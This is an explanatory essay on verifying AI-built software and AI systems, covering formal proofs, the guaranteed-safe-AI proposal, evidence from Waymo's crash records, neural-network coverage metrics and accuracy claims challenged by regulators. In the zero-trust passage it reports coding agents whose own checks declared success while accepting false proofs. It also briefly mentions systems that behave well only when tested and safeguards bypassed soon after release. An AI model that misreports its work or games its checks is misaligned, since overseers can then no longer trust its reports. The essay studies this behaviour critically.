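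Keles's proposal seems right, although changing the wording alone will not fix much. "Proved security properties of 123 libraries" already has the recommended form, but readers still cannot tell which properties Claude proved. Readers learn most from the list of limits, and Keles credits both Anthropic and Google DeepMind with providing one. Keles also doubts that a list could ever be complete for software close to its users, because engineers can define correct behaviour for a database but have no formula for a good user interface.

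Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for Runtime Verification, a formal-methods company, make a related argument in *The proof is in the spec*. They hold that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. Someone verifying a queue shared by several processes, for example, must first decide whether the theorem should be about memory safety, the order of items or what happens when memory runs out. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but Lim and colleagues at the National University of Singapore reached much the same one.

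A specification can be wrong without the proof checker detecting the error. In one example, researchers asked a language model to formalise the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. This made the false statement provable, because in logic an if-then statement is true whenever its premise is impossible. A theorem about software can be empty in the same way if it states that the software is safe for every input that meets a condition no input can meet.

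Tolmach and Klaus also warn about agents that read a program and write their own model of it. In one benchmark, AI models from leading laboratories scored nearly 100% on the syntax of such descriptions but about 46% on whether they matched the real code. The October proofs avoid this problem by working on the machine code itself and generating the theorem mechanically, but this meant that Anthropic and Theorem had to accept whatever the harnesses tested.

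### Whole classes of error

The proofs are still important. kirancodes considers the clean result in lean-zip's own code more remarkable than the two bugs. The Claude agent, which did not know about the proofs, wrote that the design had "eliminated entire classes of bugs" common in compression software. An ordinary security fix removes one bug, but ruling out a whole class also protects against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Memory faults are especially valuable to rule out because attackers can often use them to take control of a computer.

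Lean-zip's protection from memory faults comes more from the language than from the round-trip theorem, because Lean prevents most memory faults in any program written in it. The libraries in OSS-Fuzz are a stronger example, because many of them are written in C, which has no such protection. For those libraries, a no-crash proof rules out memory faults on every input below the limit, provided that other programs use the library as the harness does and the models are accurate. Such a proof is useful even if the library also has logic bugs.

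### A checked output and an unchecked network

These proofs tell us about software that a language model wrote or analysed. They do not tell us about the language model. The aircraft proofs had the form P(x, f(x)) for every x in X, where f was the network. Now let f be a language model and c a compression program that it wrote. The theorem about the program is

for every d in D, Q(d, c(d)).

Here d stands for data to be compressed, not for a prompt to the model, and f does not appear. Rocq's kernel would accept the same proof from a student or from a program that typed at random, so its acceptance is no evidence that the model is honest or that its next program will be good.

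Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A company that releases only programs the checker has accepted can promise that they all have the stated property, however unreliable the model is. The promise holds as long as the model cannot change the theorem or exploit a bug in the checker. Keles notes that whenever a new Lean proof appears, people now discuss whether it exploits such a bug.

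The number of proofs a model completes is a test result, and it is evidence of how often the model succeeds on similar problems. Anthropic also released specifications that Claude had failed to prove, and any success rate would need to include those.

Agents' reports are much weaker evidence than a kernel's verdict. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), researchers had agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, build programs that check the answers of automated solvers. One agent's validator reported complete success although its rules accepted a false proof. Another agent's checker passed verification but could still print the wrong verdict. In every such case, the agent's own checks had passed, and independent review or further testing found the fault. The researchers could not tell honest mistakes from attempts to game the task, and concluded that "only checks they [the agents] cannot influence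 are evidence".

A vendor could truthfully advertise a coding agent whose programs all come with machine-checked proofs, while having no proof about the agent itself. If the agent can also send email or delete files, the proofs about the programs it writes give a customer no reason to expect that it will do those things safely.

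## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a compression program can ignore the outside world, because the program only turns bytes into other bytes. When an AI system sends email or steers a car, people want to know what its actions will lead to, and proving that requires a mathematical description of how the world responds. In May 2024, 17 researchers proposed giving AI systems guarantees of this kind. They included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who had helped build Reluplex. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes the approach as a family of methods that share three parts.

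### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, using the world model to work out the effects. With f for the system, X for the situations it may face, W for the world model and S for the specification, the strongest possible result is:

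for every x in X, and every outcome o that W allows after f(x), S(o).

The proof about the hospital's dosing network showed only that the dose it outputs is at most 40 milligrams. With a model of how patients absorb and clear the drug, the hospital could try to prove that the amount in the blood never becomes toxic. This result would be much closer to what the hospital wants to know, but it could be wrong for real patients if the model of the body contains a mistake.

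In this proposal, a "guarantee" can be a proof that the system always meets its specification, or a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation, such as one in a million per year. If neither is available, an estimate of that limit also counts, provided it is certain to converge as the computer runs for longer. Such an estimate could still be far too low when the developer has to decide whether to release the system.

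Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; the training data contains the assumptions implicitly | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
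| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof or sound bound that people can read and check |

Verifier Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing. At Level 6, the search would eventually cover every input if it ran forever, and at Level 8 the developer can also calculate how much remains uncovered. Level 9 gives a sound limit on the probability of failure, which can include a proof that the probability is zero. The researchers say that strong guarantees need at least Level 8, but their own definition of guaranteed safety would accept Level 6. A buyer who is offered a "guaranteed safe" system should therefore ask which level its verifier reached.

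Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want guarantees because they think testing cannot justify enough confidence in very capable systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. As an example of what theory can add, they say about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while later engineering brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but an AI system, unlike a bridge, might seek out conditions its designers overlooked.

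### A car that has to stop in time

One example in the proposal is a driverless car. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, plus a smaller set that a backup system must follow when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. The world model covers the car's own components, the weather, the road, and how other drivers and pedestrians behave. Experts would write some of this model, and the car's developers would learn the rest from data. Dalrymple and colleagues do not give a proof for this example, but a single simplified rule shows how one would work.

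Suppose the rule is that the car must never hit a person standing still in its lane. The world model assumes that the car detects the person from at least 30 metres away, starts braking within half a second, and then loses at least 6 metres per second of speed every second. From a speed of v metres per second, the car needs at most

0.5v + v²/12 metres

to stop. At 16 metres per second, or about 58 kilometres an hour, that is 29.3 metres. Lower speeds need less, so a verifier can prove the rule for every speed up to that limit.

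On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second each second. The car would need 40 metres to stop, and it would hit the person at about 32 kilometres an hour. The theorem would still be true, but its premise about the brakes would be false. The guarantee holds on a real road only if what actually happens is among the outcomes the world model allows, though the model need not predict which one. An engineer can therefore make the model conservative by assuming the weaker braking everywhere, which lowers the speed limit to about 49 kilometres an hour.

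Engineers can also check the assumptions while the car is driving. The proposal includes runtime monitors, programs that detect conditions outside the world model and switch to the backup system, ideally before anything goes wrong. A monitor could detect wheels slipping in the rain and slow the car down. The 30-metre assumption is harder to check, because a monitor that relies on the same camera cannot detect a person the camera has missed. A second sensor helps if its failures are independent of the camera's. If a camera and a radar each miss one person in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same person one time in a million. The rate will be higher if snow or an odd angle can defeat both at once.

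Some doubt about the model will remain, and the proposal includes a simple way of carrying it into the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

At one step per second, an hour's drive has n = 3,600 steps. If ε is one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability is only 2.7%. The car would probably do much better, since most errors in the model would not cause a collision, but the proof no longer guarantees this. Raising the figure to 99% requires an ε below about one in 358,000.

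The obvious way for the developer to estimate ε is by observation. By the rule of three, showing that ε is this small would take more than a million independent and representative seconds of driving, or about 300 hours, in which the model never failed. The guarantee would then depend on a test result as well as a proof, so "guaranteed" is a strong word for it. It would still be better evidence than the test alone, because the proof covers every combination of speed and distance within the model.

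### The claim that proof is the only path

The year before, two of the 17 researchers, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had made a more sweeping claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that mathematical proof is the only path to controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking. Their central point is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People could therefore require an untrusted AI to supply a proof with each program or action it proposes, and accept only those whose proofs pass a small, reliable checker.

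Under the proposal, hardware would enforce the requirement for a proof of compliance. A graphics processor would not run a program without such a proof, and a drone would not fly without one. In the proposal's example, terrorists use AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it by drone. Provable checks would stop them at every stage, beginning with a design system that would not produce a molecule unless it was provably safe for humans.

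Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the AI systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would rewrite those as ordinary programs with proofs. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case where a network learned to add numbers, a tool extracted its method as Python code, and a verifier proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Extracting everything a large language model has learned would be a far larger task. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach does not require this extraction, because the AI system can remain a black box if the verifier can still establish that its outputs are safe.

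The argument from impossibility is correct about theorems, but Tegmark and Omohundro apply it too quickly to physical machines. They say that the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". The 2024 proposal, which both men signed, is more careful. It says that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware, and that a model of human behaviour probably could not be both understandable and highly accurate. Tegmark also asks for less in his talk than in the 2023 paper. He suggests making AGI illegal unless it has provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, and compares this to the rules for selling drugs, which regulators approve on the basis of tests in clinical trials.

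### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson made the most direct criticism of these ideas in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, published in August 2024. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to work from. Even with such rules, engineers would rarely have good enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Dickson finds it puzzling that leading researchers have mostly dismissed limitations that working engineers have understood for decades.

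The 2024 proposal had already acknowledged part of this in a footnote, which says that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics, even with a perfect theory. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that one proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown.

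Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Another is that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model they are at least written down. These two replies are fair, but they justify making assumptions explicit more than they justify the word "guaranteed".

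Their remaining reply is that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself show that accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a planner only needs to predict the results of the one plan it chooses, and it can choose one whose results are easy to predict. A verifier, however, has to cover everything the system might do. The planner's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network in a form that no human expert could audit.

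Omohundro replied to Dickson in a comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of the specific points but concluded instead that people should design systems whose safety can be verified. He also expected much more powerful adversaries within a decade, so he thought engineers' limited use of formal methods today was a weak guide to what they will need.

This is the best answer to Dickson, and it works well in narrow domains. The 2024 proposal suggests starting with machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that a synthesiser refuses every sequence on a fixed list involves matching strings of letters, not modelling human biology. But refusing those sequences is a much weaker property than safety for humans, since the list may omit a dangerous one.

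Even simple physical objects are hard to prove guarantees about. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of provable hardware include a lock that opens only with the correct key. In an online discussion of such designs, one participant proposed a bet on mechanical locks. The sceptic would win unless, by the end of 2026, somebody had produced a formally verified lock design, proved that the lock could not be picked, and made at least three copies.

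Sanjit Seshia, another of the 17, and his colleagues had set out the general difficulties in 2022, along with 15 principles for overcoming them. The first difficulty is the environment. Engineers traditionally handle uncertainty by modelling an environment that can do anything within stated limits. This is safe but can make the proof useless. If pedestrians on the pavement might step into the road at any moment, the verifier will always find a possible accident when a car passes close to them at 50 kilometres an hour, so the car could satisfy the specification only by driving very slowly past everybody.

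Seshia and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of model, using probabilities where people can estimate them reliably and unrestricted behaviour elsewhere. The probabilities also need a margin for error. They recommend working backwards from the system to find the weakest assumptions that would make it safe, and then monitoring those assumptions during use. Researchers have done this in simple cases. The method does not specify what the car should do when an assumption fails too late for the backup system to help.

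### Writing down what people want

Writing the specification is a separate problem, because even a perfect model of traffic would not define a pedestrian. A camera network has to recognise people on foot, in wheelchairs, in costumes and half hidden behind vans, and nobody has a formula that covers them all. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead. "Keep at least two metres from every object" is easy to formalise, and engineers can then calculate what the camera network must get right for the car to keep that distance.

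This narrows the problem, but the proof for the whole car will still contain a premise about the camera, such as the 30 metres in the braking example, and the evidence for that premise will usually come from testing. The verifiers that can handle small networks for aircraft cannot yet prove that a camera recognises people in general, because they too would need a definition of a person.

Specifications for chatbots are even harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on the listener's circumstances and much else that the chatbot cannot know. Requiring it never to give advice it believes is harmful would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A developer could choose something easier to measure, such as how often users complain, but a system that optimises hard for few complaints may learn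 to keep people happy while advising them badly.

They reply that many safety methods face the same problem, and that AI can help people write better specifications, for example by finding cases where two drafts conflict. Somebody still has to decide which draft is right. Another option is to make the specification stricter than necessary, such as by forbidding a system to influence anything outside a narrow task, but a system that meets it may be much less useful.

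### From guaranteed AI to verified infrastructure

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has tried to put the idea into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was David Dalrymple. Under the original plan, one group of projects would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, and another would develop specialised AI systems that could use those tools. ARIA also wanted AI assistants to help people review the models and guarantees, which would address the risk that nobody reads them.

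In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan for specialised AI systems to focus on the tools. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, so a broader toolkit would be more useful to the next generation of AI. As an example of this progress, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which might have taken a human engineer two to 17 weeks.

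Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, has since taken over as director. ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Under its revised thesis, the programme still aims for quantitative assurance for AI that balances an electricity grid, manages supply chains or helps design clinical trials. A grid seems the most promising of these, because engineers already have good equations for power flows, whereas a clinical trial involves human biology, which Dickson doubted anyone could model.

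Keystone, one of the programme's new projects, involves researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the team has begun building software that serves language models to users, with machine-checked proofs that the software is correct. Requests from several customers often share one graphics processor, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another or cut off the service for everyone. ARIA's call for such projects says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

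That principle has already worked for the cheap software proofs of 2026, so Keystone's goal looks achievable too. But Keystone's theorems, like those proofs, will not be about the language model itself. The programme's early work is therefore much more likely to produce guarantees about the computers around an AI system than about the system's effects on the world, which the 2024 proposal addressed.

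Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving have also turned to infrastructure. In June 2026, they published a study of what formal-methods researchers consider important and tractable. They asked whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, according to the summary in *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a page on the public discussion site Society Speaks. Importance and tractability are worth assessing separately. A proof that an AI system will never harm anyone would be enormously important, but nobody can yet state the theorem. Keeping two customers' data apart is a smaller goal that engineers can state precisely enough to start work.

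*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that coding agents could make such proofs practical for many parts of the infrastructure, and the later work on open-source libraries supports this. It also says verification guarantees that AI systems and their infrastructure "behave exactly as intended". Cohn's objection to the claims about VIPER applies here too, because a proof covers only what people have specified.

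## Driverless cars and the evidence of miles driven

Nobody has written a formula that defines safe driving in city traffic, so the makers of driverless cars cannot prove mathematically that their cars drive safely. They test the cars instead, and the evidence they advertise most is a low crash rate over many miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, one of the longest public tests of any learned system.

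### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as people. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher takes

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

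without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had then driven about 1.3 million miles.

The requirement of 275 million miles is a minimum that applies only if nobody dies. A fleet five times as safe as human drivers would have only a 55% chance of driving that far without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

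Proving an improvement takes far more driving. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, one would expect about 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with the fleet. Chance typically moves a count of 43 up or down by about 6.6, its square root. The gap of 11 is about 1.6 times that, just enough to meet the 95% standard. But in about half of such trials, the fleet would have more than 43 deaths and miss the standard. An 80% chance of meeting it takes 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the fleet is only 5% safer.

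| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

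Measuring the injury rate takes far fewer miles than measuring the death rate because injuries are about 70 times as common. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before companies put the cars on sale. Waymo has since collected its miles by running a taxi service, so most of the evidence came after the public had begun to share the road with the cars.

### Waymo's comparison

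Waymo publishes its results and the underlying data on a web page. It counts its own crashes from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. It uses police records and mileage estimates from the same counties for human drivers. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Both crash counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

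The table converts Waymo's published rates into numbers of crashes over the same distance. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
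| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

Even the lower end of each range is a large improvement. Three serious crashes are enough to support a conclusion, because chance alone would almost never produce so few when 58 were expected.

The human rate is less certain than these ranges suggest. People don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injuries of any severity to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so if some of those crashes also go unreported, the comparisons understate its cars' advantage.

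Evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. Waymo (2025) had left Atlanta out of the comparison in its release notes the previous September because it had driven too few miles there.

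Waymo's own researchers designed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, provided an outside check in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Robotaxi companies reported scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention, so Teoh and colleagues read accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

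By this method, Waymo's crash rate over 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 was 68% below the human rate, with a range of 60% to 75%. Its injury-crash rate was 81% lower. The judgments were subjective, but they rest on different assumptions from Waymo's adjustment, so the agreement between the two methods is good evidence. The researchers still had to take the mileage from Waymo, and they could not calculate rates for its competitors, which don't publish comparable figures. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data collection system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

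Comparisons based on the smaller sample also quickly become less certain when the crashes are divided by type. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that figure was based on three crashes, and its range ran from 62% below to 269% above. Waymo's more recent figures, from over five times as many miles, suggest that its cars are much safer around cyclists than human drivers are.

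### Whether there is enough evidence about deaths

Waymo includes deaths in its other categories rather than listing them separately, saying that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At RAND's rate, one would expect about three deaths over 271 million miles, and even a record with no deaths would fall slightly short of the 275 million miles required.

The number of miles needed depends on the benchmark. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash for every 100 million miles driven off the freeways. This rate is twice RAND's, partly because a crash between two cars counts twice. Waymo's cars were in no fatal crashes during the study, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. At the higher rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be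 enough to show that Waymo was no worse than human drivers. Its current 271 million miles would be enough if its cars had been in one fatal crash, but not two.

Waymo also cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging if the simulation is accurate, but they cannot show whether driverless cars would cause new kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers don't.

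### Which human drivers to compare

Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low" in a headline. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below it does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on roads as they are. It would also like a benchmark of sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. In simulations, it compares its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard.

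Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re led and Waymo helped carry out. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, which mostly answers the objection. The study does not establish how Waymo's cars compare with a careful driver, which people who drive carefully may want to know before taking a robotaxi.

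Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, so they carry fewer people who could be hurt. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries. This is a good reply because empty seats do not affect the number of airbag crashes.

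The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars have driven. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither side of the comparison includes much driving in snow.

### The school buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a stopped school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which had not caused this fault in earlier releases. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and after that a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive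 past to clear the road.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo sent it a letter on 5 November with reassurances about the updates. Some of the cars in those five cases may not yet have received the fix. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were getting on and off buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused and said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

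The violations continued, and by mid-January the district had counted 24 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, described one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus, which makes Waymo's claim to be better than people easier to believe, but the law requires every driver to stop.

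In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix had been adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that Waymo reports no citations since March and that NHTSA has not reached a finding. The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while the period afterwards was longer and the fleet drove more. To judge the fix, one would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

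None of these incidents affected Waymo's crash figures, because nobody was hit. Even injuries might barely have changed them. An overall crash rate is the sum, over all situations, of

share of miles in the situation × crash rate in that situation.

Suppose that one mile in 100,000 involves a stopped school bus, and that a Waymo car injures somebody in one of every 1,000 such miles. Those miles would be about 1,500 times as dangerous as Waymo's average. But they would add only 0.01 injury crashes per million miles, raising the rate from 0.67 to 0.68. The rate for human drivers is 3.77, so Waymo could still truthfully report 82% fewer injury crashes.

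### New software and old miles

The RAND calculation assumes that every mile tests the same driver. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini explaining that the inference requires both the system and its use to stay the same. Waymo changes its software regularly and adds up the miles from every release. By June 2025 it had driven 96 million miles, according to Understanding AI, all before the release that introduced the school-bus fault.

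Waymo defends pooling miles across releases by arguing that road-safety researchers often group different versions of a technology, and that dividing the miles would leave too little data about each version. It also notes that recent miles make up most of the total. These are reasonable arguments for a claim about the service's record so far, but a passenger tonight will ride with the current release, and the pooled miles include earlier ones.

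A new release would need nearly four weeks of driving by the whole fleet to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three the release would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives a total of just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet drove roughly 4 million miles a week over the next three months.

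Showing that a new release was no worse than Waymo's record would take about 270 million miles, as many as the fleet has driven in total. A release ten times as dangerous as the average so far would still have almost a one-in-five chance of causing no serious injury in its first four weeks. Minor injuries are more common, so they would give an earlier warning, but only if the fault in the release caused them too.

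A developer can apply evidence from an earlier version to an updated one by arguing that the update changed nothing relevant. The school-bus fault shows how hard this is for a learned driver, because a change to how the system predicted other vehicles' behaviour caused a failure in a feature that had previously worked. For this reason, Waymo evaluates each candidate against acceptance criteria before release, and argues in a safety case that the risk is reasonable, instead of using its crash record to approve the release. It then uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

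### What the tests cover

Tests that a developer can repeat before each release are useful only if they cover the right things. For ordinary software, engineers often measure code coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests have run. Low coverage is a clear warning that much of the code is untested, but high coverage means little for a neural network. The network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every input, and its learned behaviour is in the weights, the numbers that the code multiplies by.

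The toy network from the aircraft proofs makes this concrete:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, one unit is positive and the other is zero. This single test runs every line of code and both branches of the ReLU function, so code coverage is 100%.

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei, Yinzhi Cao, Junfeng Yang and Suman Jana proposed neuron coverage, a measure better suited to neural networks. It is the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. With the threshold at zero, the first test of the toy network covers half its units. Their tool altered images to activate units not yet activated and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors, including cases where a driving network steered the wrong way when a road image was darkened.

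But a test can activate a unit without revealing a fault. A second test of the toy network, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, raises neuron coverage to 100%. Both tests give y = 0.7, so a tester with full code and neuron coverage would still not know that y exceeds 0.99 at a = 1 and b = 0.

Later experiments found similar problems in real networks. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Zenan Li and colleagues argued that such tools found errors mainly because they searched for adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network, and not because of the coverage itself. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the measure directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). The tests they generated to increase neuron coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and produced a less balanced range of outputs.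 A developer's report of 95% neuron coverage therefore gives a buyer very little reason to expect fewer failures.

Scenario coverage measures how thoroughly tests cover the situations of use, rather than the network's internals. It starts from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the developer intends the car to drive, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Engineers divide these conditions into factors and check which combinations they have tested. Six factors with five values each give 15,625 combinations. Twenty-five well-chosen tests can include every pair of values from different factors, but they may miss a fault that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

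This kind of coverage is more relevant to safety because a gap in it is a situation that somebody can describe and test. Developers can also rerun the scenarios in simulation for each new release, which they cannot do with 271 million miles of real traffic. They can test how the cars respond to a stopped school bus as often as they like, even if the cars rarely encounter one on the road.

The percentage still depends on who wrote the list and how finely they divided it. If "stopped school bus" counted as covered once the car had stopped, Waymo's faulty release could have passed the test, since some of its cars stopped and then drove on. A photograph in Ekbatani's article shows Waymo testing its software around school buses with the Austin district in December 2025. The car that drove past a bus there on 12 January had recognised that it should stop and request help. A test could have caught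 that failure only if it also included the assistant in Michigan.

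## Product accuracy claims challenged by US regulators

Waymo publishes its crash data, so outsiders can recalculate its rates and dispute its comparison with human drivers. Companies that advertise an accuracy figure for an AI product often keep the evidence to themselves, and customers may learn what that evidence was only if a regulator asks for it. In 2024 and 2025, American regulators settled cases over such claims with three companies. One sold hospital summaries, another a detector of AI-written text, and the third face-recognition software.

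### Fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that uses a language model to summarise patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Such a model can hallucinate, for example by listing a drug the patient never took. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In an earlier press release about its first million summaries, the company had said it was on track for a rate of less than one in a million, and referred to its "hallucination guarantee".

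Texas announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), at least four major hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. The Attorney General alleges that Pieces made deceptive claims about accuracy, but also says, less strongly, that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The announcement gives no estimate of the true error rate.

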